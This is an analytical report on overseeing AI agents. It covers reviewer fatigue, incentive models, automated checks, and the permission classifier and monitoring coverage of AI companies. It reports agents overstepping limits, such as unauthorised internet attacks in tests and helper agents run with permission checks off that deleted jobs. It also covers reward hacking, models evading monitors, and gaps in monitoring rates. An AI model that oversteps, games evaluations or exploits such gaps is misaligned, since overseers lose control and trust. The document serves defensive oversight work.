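Reviews can also affect work that nobody reviews, even if nobody intends harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. For example, critics of paying teachers according to test scores worry that teachers will spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

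Their formal example is a building contractor who can divide time between working carefully and finishing on schedule. The homeowner can measure only the second. Suppose the contractor is content to work 40 hours for a fixed fee and will split them as the homeowner asks, say 30 hours on care and 10 on speed. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all 40 hours on speed and the homeowner gets a badly built house on time. To get some of both, the homeowner must pay the same for an hour of either. Care can't earn a bonus because the homeowner can't measure it, so the best contract in this example is a fixed fee with no bonus for speed.

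AI agents don't earn wages, but a company can create the same problem if it uses review scores to train an agent, choose its next model or rewrite its instructions. If it picks models only by how much managers like their memos, it may end up with one that writes excellent memos and handles the customer table carelessly. The reverse can also happen, because a script can score a sync more easily than anyone can score a memo. Either kind of work may be neglected if it doesn't affect the score, however important it looks.

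Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has limited effort to divide and responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its principal (the person or company it works for) wants. They prove that such an agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

An agent might do two equally important kinds of work, only one of which affects its score. If it gives equal weight to the score and to the company's real goals, the scored work has an effective weight of 1, because it counts toward both, and the other work has a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored work instead of the ideal 50%, and the quality of the unscored work falls by about 37%.

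Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of an agent's work as its tools multiply. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each pair of tools that work together. If every pair matters, an agent with five tools has 15 things to evaluate, while one with 20 tools has 210. A company that runs two evaluations per tool would cover 67% of them for the smaller agent and 19% for the larger one. This count probably exaggerates the problem, since many pairs hardly interact and some faults matter far more than others. The proof also treats the list of evaluated qualities as fixed. Random checks whose results count towards the score would give every kind of work some weight, which should reduce the distortion but not remove it.

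Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that don't require better measurement. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them, and it can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The company could likewise use one agent for memos and another for the customer table, each with only the permissions its work requires. This would also limit the damage either agent could do.

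### When to announce the checks

An organisation can tell people how often it checks, which tasks it checks, or neither. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) explains when it helps to reveal exactly what will be checked. Suppose ten police cars can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers gain $10 from speeding along a mile. If the fine is $200 and nobody knows where the cars are, the average fine for speeding is $20 a mile, so nobody speeds. In this example, the police should keep the locations secret, because announcing them would free drivers to speed on the other 90 miles.

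If the fine is only $50, speeding costs an average of $5 a mile, so drivers will speed along the whole road. The police should then announce the locations, since drivers will at least slow down on those ten miles. Lazear applies this to school tests. Students who find learning very hard may ignore a test that could cover anything, but they will learn a short list of topics if the teacher announces it.

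*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that it can make sense to concentrate policing in short, randomly chosen periods. In the false-invoice example, employees stop cheating only if the company checks more than 10% of invoices. If it can check only 6%, spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. Each week it could instead pick half of its departments at random, announce the choice and check 12% of their invoices, which would deter cheating in those departments.

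These results apply more clearly to the employees who instruct agents than to the agents themselves. If an agent doesn't fear punishment, telling it which tasks people will check only helps it avoid the checks. Announcing the review rates is less risky, because the equalising rule already assumes that the opponent knows them. But the rates reveal which tasks the company considers safe, and someone who knows that one of those tasks isn't safe could exploit that. The company can announce any check that covers every task of a kind, such as human approval for every token that allows deletions, because it leaves no unchecked tasks to exploit.

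### A plan for accidents and sabotage

The company can prepare for both accidents and sabotage. The table uses the different review times and catch rates from the first example, with 6,000 minutes a week, 200 judgment-heavy tasks, 100 high-reach routine tasks and 7,900 ordinary ones. The last column gives the chance that reviewers notice at least one of 50 harmful acts hidden among the ordinary tasks.

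| Use of the 6,000 minutes | Accidental harm prevented | Worst expected loss from one deliberate act | Chance of noticing any of 50 small acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-heavy tasks only | 200 | 100 | 0% |
| All high-reach routine tasks, then judgment-heavy tasks | 202.3 | 51.7 | 0% |
| The same, with 100 minutes for randomly chosen ordinary tasks | 199.9 | 52.5 | 44% |

The last plan moves only five of the 100 review hours away from judgment-heavy work. It prevents almost as much accidental harm as spending all 100 hours on that work, roughly halves the worst loss from a single deliberate act, and gives the company a fair chance of noticing a series of small deliberate acts. The result depends on how quickly people can check high-reach routine tasks. If each check took 30 minutes instead of two, checking all 100 of those tasks would take half of the review time.

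The remaining loss of about 52 comes from judgment-heavy tasks, because reviewers miss half of the faults in the work they read. Even if they read all 200 tasks, the worst loss would still be 50, and it could be higher if a saboteur hides the fault carefully. To reduce the loss much further, the company's reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the faults.

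## Give human reviewers a load they can handle

The share of faults that reviewers catch depends partly on how many tasks they examine in a row and how often they find anything wrong. Sending them more routine work gives them more tasks to examine in a row and makes faults rarer, which can lower the share they catch and sometimes even the total number.

### Watching for rare events

Research on this problem began during the Second World War, when British airmen on long patrols missed more German submarines on their radar screens as the hours passed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the first commission to study the problem went to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and had to notice an occasional double step.

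The accuracy of people watching for signals fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes. People also noticed fewer signals when more harmless events appeared each minute, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same. A reviewer who has to read log entries twice as fast may therefore miss more problems, even if problems are no less common than before.

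*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research and finds that psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. People may get worse at telling signals from harmless events, become more reluctant to report signals, or stop looking for a while. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

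Reviewing logs is more like searching still pictures for rare targets than watching a radar screen, because a log entry stays visible until the reviewer moves on, while a radar signal vanishes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied this kind of search in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. Their main result, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, was that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

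Suppose a reviewer at the invented company gets 20 suspicious tasks, ten of them faulty, and misses faults at the first of these rates, 7%. The reviewer catches 9.3 faults on average. A cautious manager then adds 980 routine tasks, which contain two more faults. The reviewer now has 50 times as many tasks to check, and only 1.2% of them are faulty. If the reviewer now misses 30% of the faults, the average catch falls to 8.4.

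The effect may be larger for very rare faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Routine tasks in the running example go wrong 0.1% of the time. The plan for dividing review time put high-reach routine tasks first on the assumption that reviewers catch 90% of their faults. If reviewers catch less than 67%, the order reverses. Comparing two account numbers is easier than searching a cluttered picture, so 90% may still be right, but the company should measure the actual rate.

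#### Can the effect be reduced?

Some of the misses seem to be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer. People who see almost nothing but harmless pictures get used to pressing "no" quickly, and may notice the target a moment too late. An office can easily apply the same remedy by holding approved actions for a minute so the reviewer can withdraw approval.

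Even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss targets more often when they are rare, and haste doesn't fully explain this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture people hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Dividing the kinds of target between people looks more promising, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which this reduced misses. For example, one reviewer could look for wrong bank details and another for excessive permissions.

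Becker and colleagues had more success with a different method. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary pictures contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, with few false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra pictures. This limits what an organisation can expect from seeded failures, which are known faults placed among the real work. Planted wrong dates may help reviewers notice wrong dates without making them better at noticing a token with too many permissions.

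### Trusting a system that is usually right

Reviewers also see the agent's conclusions and may accept one even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. They may also become complacent, checking less because the agent has seldom failed. If the office agent reports a sync without errors, a complacent manager doesn't open the table. A manager with automation bias opens it, sees an odd account number and assumes the agent had a reason.

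The bias can be strong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of medical images gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% when the AI suggested a wrong one.

People can also rely on AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true while showing them an AI model's estimate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgment only slightly less accurate. The larger problem was that they trusted themselves too much, and they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's confident estimates. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people.

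That is good advice for catching accidental errors if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it rates 90% likely are true. It would be bad advice for catching sabotage, because an agent that hides a false payment has a strong incentive to express confidence in it.

#### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents get little practice at the work itself, so they gradually lose the skill to recognise mistakes. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, because they only see it when it asks for something. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over.

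Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards agents for writing smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, often several steps ahead. The difference is real, but nobody seems to have followed the same reviewers of agents for long enough to show whether they lose skill, or how quickly.

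### What a 93% approval rate means

The figure mentioned earlier, that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A careful user would also accept most requests if most of them were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove approval fatigue.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two users each accept 93% of the requests. The careful user reads them all and refuses the ten dangerous ones, along with 60 harmless ones that they didn't want. The careless user refuses 70 more or less at random, so about nine of the dangerous ones get through.

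Dangerous requests seem to be uncommon. An automated monitor that Anthropic ran on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents blocked only 0.4% of them. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some came from sessions where an employee had refused the action, and others from problems discovered afterwards. People evidently catch some of these actions and miss others, but Anthropic doesn't report how many fall into each group.

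To detect carelessness, an organisation needs to know how many bad requests people accept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some indirect signs: reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, refusals decline over a session, or a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers track reading time can leave a request open without reading it.

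### Why careful checking gets more expensive

Reviewers also have less reason to check carefully as agents improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because they spend nearly all their effort checking work that was already correct.

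Suppose checking a task properly takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and reveals any error. The company pays a bonus B for every task that turns out correct, and the AI makes an error in a share p of tasks. A careful reviewer earns B − 1 per task, while one who approves everything earns B × (1 − p). Careful checking is worthwhile only if B is at least 1/p, which is $10 when the AI errs on 10% of tasks, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%.

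Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids the problem. A better-designed bonus can slow the increase, but the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors disappear. Random spot checks that only record whether the result was correct don't solve it either, because an approved task is nearly always correct whether or not anyone read it. They propose planting errors in a fixed share of tasks and paying people for catching them. In the example, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying $20 for each one caught would cost about $1 per task, however reliable the AI is.

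In these models, reviewers care only about money and effort. A real administrator may also check bank details out of professional pride, or because mistakes lead to calls from angry customers. But pride doesn't give administrators more time, and measuring them by the number of tasks they clear gives them a reason to skim.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a related choice, in which a worker can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. Workers weigh the benefit of success against the effort each option takes, but the employer loses more from a failure than they do. In the model, workers delegate either every task or none, and a small difference in ability can move a worker from one to the other. Workers who are poor at checking may delegate without checking at all, and a better AI can make this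 worse by leading more of them to delegate.

This is a mathematical model rather than an experiment, but Huang and colleagues show how it could be applied to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases. With AI assistance, the clinician took about a third less time but matched them in 39.5% of cases. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. These results are only an illustration, since they come from one person and the drop with AI assistance amounts to two cases.

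In the model, more workers check when the employer pays them for checks it can observe. A click on "approve" wouldn't count as such a check, because it looks the same whether or not anyone read the request.

### The point where more review does harm

Turan combines a human reviewer of limited capacity with a program that scores 125 agent actions for risk, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest proceed. If the threshold is low, the program sends nearly everything. In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

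| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the program sends an intermediate number of actions for human review. If it sends too few, dangerous ones go ahead unreviewed, and if it sends too many, the reviewer stops reading them properly.

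Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. If reviewers get steadily worse with every item, a middle setting can unsurprisingly work best, so the model shows what would follow from fatigue but not how much fatigue there is. The percentages are also high because Turan chose mostly difficult actions and the program is bad at ranking them. The labels are debatable too, since three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.

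The model also leaves out rest. If breaks restore attention, as they did in Mackworth's experiments, a reviewer's capacity applies to one session, not the whole day. An organisation can estimate that capacity by comparing catch rates early and late in a session.

But a light load doesn't guarantee a good review. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest work.

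### Arranging the work

#### Short sessions and a limit on load

The vigilance experiments support sessions of about 20 minutes, although nobody has established the right length for reviewing agents. Checking the company's 100 high-reach routine tasks takes 200 minutes a week. One person could check them all in an afternoon, but several people would probably catch more errors if they split the work into ten sessions of ten tasks, spread over the week.

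A limit also needs a rule for the tasks that exceed it. Irreversible actions, such as deleting backups, should wait for the next session. Reversible ones can go ahead and join the pool for random sampling. Without such a rule, reviewers will tend to clear the queue by reading faster.

#### Rotation

Moving people between tasks could relieve boredom, but it won't make rare faults any less rare. The better reason for rotation is to preserve skill. *The Institutional Window* contains a simple model of this, in which people learn from handling the AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill, they must work on at least this share of cases without leaning on the AI:

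h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures and γ is how quickly they forget. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. Few companies would use an agent on those terms. The share is lower if people also learn from checking correct work, which they presumably do to some extent. The monthly exercise suggested earlier, in which people run a few processes without the agent, may be enough in practice, but this proposal is untested.

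#### Batches or single items

An agent can ask about each action or finish a piece of work and present all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues favour batches because people can judge related changes better side by side. They cite no direct test with agents, but the vigilance finding about event rates partly supports batching because a batch replaces many small decisions with one.

Batches work best when a single check covers everything in them. A table of fifty refunds sorted by bank account shows that six went to the same account, which fifty separate prompts would not. But one careless click can approve all fifty. Any irreversible request that could have wide effects, such as one for a token that permits deletions, should stay separate so that it isn't approved by accident with the rest.

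#### Pointing reviewers to the steps that matter

In a long transcript, reviewers may spend most of their time on steps that change nothing important. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can pick out the decisions a person ought to check, such as a clean-up that deletes data the user wanted to keep. They also built a tool that groups the evidence in a transcript by what the agent was doing and links each group to its source. The tool improved results for most of the eight models. But on real coding sessions, the best score for identifying the decision a user later objected to was only about 0.52 out of 1.

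These scores measure the models' choices, and we still lack a study of whether people catch more faults with such help. Highlighting could also lead reviewers to skip whatever the model hasn't marked, since *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people favour the parts of a display where signals are most likely. Adding a few randomly chosen unmarked steps to the review would give reviewers a reason to look elsewhere and show how often the model overlooks something.

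#### Asking for a finding

Most approval screens present a yes-or-no question, which works poorly for catching rare faults. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most like the target, whether or not the target was there. This eliminated the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. But the effect came back when other researchers added a question about whether the chosen item was a target.

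An office could ask the reviewer of 20 bank-detail changes to name the most doubtful one and say why. To avoid the problem with the follow-up question, someone should then compare that change with the customer's original request instead of judging it by eye. This takes one comparison per batch, which usually finds nothing wrong, and it can miss a second fault in the same batch. Unlike a click, it gives the employer an answer that can be checked, but so far it has only worked in laboratory searches.

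For memos and other judgment-heavy work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A manager deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract could read its main terms and note a provisional answer before opening the memo. This takes longer, so it makes sense for contracts where a mistake would cost the most.

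## Cover the remaining volume with automatic checks

Even rested reviewers can examine only a few hundred of the invented company's 8,200 weekly tasks, but programs can check some part of every task. Many of the most useful checks on routine work are short scripts that don't use AI.

### Checks on results

Reconciliation means comparing two records that ought to agree and explaining every difference. For the nightly customer sync, a script can compare the rows that changed in the sales database with the rows that arrived in the billing database.

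One night the agent shifts the account numbers down by a row, so B gets A's account, C gets B's and A gets C's. On another day an employee replaces B's account number in the sales database with one ending in 5512, and the agent copies it correctly.

| Check (sales database against billing database) | Accounts shifted by one row | False account entered in the sales database |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
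| Sum of the account endings | 16,293 and 16,293 | 12,985 and 12,985 |
| Each customer's account | Three differences | No differences |

Counting rows and adding up the numbers both miss the shift, because the same numbers are present in a different order. Comparing each customer's account finds it at once. If the script runs before the day's refunds go out, an administrator can restore the previous night's copy for $500, while the fault would cost about $27,000 if it lasted until customers complained. None of the three checks finds the employee's change, because both databases now contain the same false number. Finding it requires a record from outside both databases, such as the customer's original request.

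The script also needs its own way to match customers between the two databases. If it reuses the agent's matching list, an error in the list will give both the same wrong answer. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out that even a simple hand-written checker shares faults with an agent if both read the records through the same connection. The checker's author may also have misunderstood the task in the same way as the person who set up the agent.

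A quick check may miss changes because it compares or reads too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that repeatedly recorded the contents of public web addresses. The content changed in 298 cases, but in 294 of them the length stayed the same, so a script that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. The company's software also stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount, which suggests it had cut off the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to show whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out. Such a record of England's Covid-19 transfers might have revealed the missing rows on the first day.

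Format checks reject impossible values, such as a date in month 13. International bank account numbers include two check digits calculated from the rest, so a program can catch almost any typing error. But that program would pass all 412 shifted accounts, because each is a valid account that belongs to somebody else.

Limits on rates and amounts reduce the damage from a fault even when nobody recognises it. A limit of $6,000 a day on refunds, twice the office's usual total, would seldom interrupt normal work, but it would stop an agent stuck in a loop paying the same refund. A limit on orders per customer request would probably have stopped Knight Capital's faulty server within seconds. A daily limit does little against small thefts spread over months, so the office also needs a limit on the total paid to each recipient over a longer period. Only a person should be able to raise either limit.

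Delays make some irreversible changes reversible. The office could hold the first refund to any newly changed account for two days and notify the customer of the change at the old phone number and email address. That gives customer B a chance to object to the false account, which the reconciliation could not find. Some customers will ignore the message, and a delay achieves nothing unless a person or program checks the change during that time.

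### Separate the duties

These checks lose most of their value if the agent can change them. Two old rules help prevent that. The first, least privilege, means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The companion report on managing agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts it first among ten principles. The second, separation of duties, means that nobody who makes a change should also approve it or keep the only record of it. This rule, mentioned earlier for access requests, applies to other sensitive work too.

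For a change of bank details, the office could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and store the customer's request | Customer service | Add requests, but not edit old ones |
| Enter the new account | Office agent | Edit bank details in the sales database |
| Copy it to billing | Sync program | Read sales records, write billing records |
| Compare the request and both databases | Reconciliation script | Read all three, change none |
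| Pay refunds | Payment program | Read billing records, pay up to the limit |
| Resolve differences | Administrator | Correct either database |

A small company may not have six people to spare, but it can run the programs under separate accounts with separate permissions. This division is weaker than it looks if one administrator holds all the passwords. Separate accounts also take more work to maintain, so the company should start with payments, permissions and backups, where mistakes do the most harm.

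#### The agent that certifies its own exceptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is a procurement agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If the three don't match, the agent records an exception for someone to investigate. Each month it also certifies how it handled its exceptions.

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives twice, the second time with a different bank account. If the agent misses the duplicate, it records no exception, and none appears on the monthly certificate. An exception will also be missing from the certificate if an employee deletes it from the exception log. Reading the certificate carefully won't reveal either problem, because it only repeats what is in the agent's log.

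Adding a second agent from the same model family might help very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which some of a reviewer's misses have the same cause as the original mistake. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of the second agent's misses come from shared causes. The second agent then catches about 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. If the internal audit team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, the company hears about 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the faults the first agent missed.

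| Who checks the procurement agent | Duplicate invoice found and reported | Altered log found and reported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, agent from the same model family, ordinary logs | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent from the same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different model plus fixed matching rules, tamper-evident logs | 60% | 60% |
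| Outside firm, different model plus fixed matching rules, tamper-evident logs | 90% | 90% |

These percentages follow from assumptions and nobody has measured them. If shared causes explained 46% of the misses instead of 90%, the 5.9% would rise to about 31%. The structural points depend less on these assumptions. Hiring an outside firm adds little if it uses the same model, and no reviewer can find a deleted entry in a log that anyone could rewrite. A fixed rule that looks for two invoices with the same supplier, number and amount will find the duplicate whichever model the company uses.

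### Monitors that read actions

Scripts work less well when the right answer depends on what someone wanted. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, a script can't look up which files the user meant to keep. An automated monitor can read the request and the proposed action and estimate whether the request covers the action.

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic built partly because users accept 93% of permission prompts anyway, divides actions into three tiers:

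1. Tools that only read, such as those for opening files or searching text, run without further checks. So do narrow kinds of command that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without further checks.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. This tier includes system commands, web requests, changes outside the folder and starting other agents.

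The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the classifier did better in tests without them.

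| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overreaching actions through. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise. If nine of the 52 actions got through, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. The sample contains only overreach that people noticed, and the classifier may do worse on overreach they didn't notice.

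The false-alarm rate is estimated more precisely, but it applies to far more actions. At 0.4%, a million screened actions would produce 4,000 false alarms, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,900 to 5,400. If 100 of the million were dangerous and the classifier blocked 83 of them, only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each block would need 136 hours to find those 83.

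Auto mode avoids most of that work by returning the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way to finish. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Ending a nightly transfer partway could leave a table half updated, so a reconciliation should still run after a monitor stops a job.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks. It also says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems.

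#### What the exempt tiers assume

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. This assumes that the folder is under version control and that someone will review the edit before it does any harm. These assumptions are often reasonable in software development. New code does nothing until someone runs it, and if the agent tries to run a script it wrote, the classifier evaluates what the script would do.

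Version control may not be enough for routine office files. For example, a payment program might read a list of refunds from a folder each evening. If the agent misplaces a decimal point in that list, the money goes out before anyone opens the file, and version control only helps explain what happened. People may never open the file. Even in established open-source AI projects, people reviewed fewer than half of the changes from the busiest accounts.

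The exemption for reading relies on later checks to catch any misuse of what the agent finds. The PocketOS agent found the token by reading an unrelated file, and the harm came from the deletion that followed. Auto mode would normally send a deletion like that to the classifier, which has to judge the deletion correctly because nothing stopped the agent from finding the token.

An office that copies this design should decide which folders to exempt from the classifier by finding out which people and programs use the files. It can exempt newsletter drafts, but not a payment list in the next folder.

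### Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access

A monitor can also search old transcripts. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had attacked real systems over the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but faulty settings had left the connection open. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had access, found three incidents, and reported them on 30 July.

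The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone undetected for more than six months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. One person reading the 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each would have needed about 150 years.

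The narrow search covered only the transcripts where Anthropic believed the problem could occur, so reading those 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed an incident anywhere else. The broad search did not depend on that belief, but it did need a sign that a simple program could recognise, such as the addresses that internet access leaves in a transcript. A customer's bank account in the wrong row leaves no comparable sign, so an equally broad search for that fault would have to compare databases instead.

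The broad search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence about how many others it could have missed. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. An organisation that finds one fault of this kind should search widely for its most obvious trace, then examine the results closely.

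### How much AI companies monitor

The companies that build these systems also have to decide which of their agents' actions to monitor. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report on the period from February to July, lists these rates for Anthropic's internal use:

| Internal activity | Share that a monitor read |
|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning from common agent software | All |
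| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Concentrating on high-impact calls is sensible, but at 0.2%, a single harmful action has only a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor.

The monitoring system did not cover all activity. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered the deletion when they found jobs missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

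Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Anthropic admits in it that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, where it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The rates in the table are therefore out of date, but Anthropic has not given new ones for each kind of activity listed.

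OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra in September, lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the protections for internal use, so the monitors cover whole runs, including the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Even so, Astra sometimes evaded detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to.

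GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies no other company that has published information about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. Google and Meta did join Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from agents the four companies use internally.

GovAI, a research organisation, argues that outsiders can't yet judge how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass later filters and reach a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. Losses at the unreported steps could be large. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter keeps 80% of those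 and reviewers recognise 70% of what they receive, the company acts on only about half of all attacks.

GovAI wants companies to report these rates, along with the share of output they monitor for each kind of use and how long they take to detect an attack. An ordinary organisation could track the same figures for its own monitors.

Automatic checks should also confirm that the monitors are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a different safeguard, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on conversations that contractors used to give feedback on models. ai.rud.is adds that the setting responsible also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying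 misuse. Comparing the number of conversations with the number the classifiers had scored each day would have revealed the gap much sooner.

### Would full coverage solve the problem?

There is a strong case that cheap monitors make much of the earlier arithmetic unnecessary. Forty random checks a week, even if they never missed a fault, would find one of the invented company's eight weekly routine faults about once every 25 weeks. A monitor that checks all 8,000 routine tasks and detects only half of the faults would flag four every week. Computing costs are falling, and OpenAI already monitors whole runs on a far larger scale. A company that can afford to check every routine task automatically should do so.

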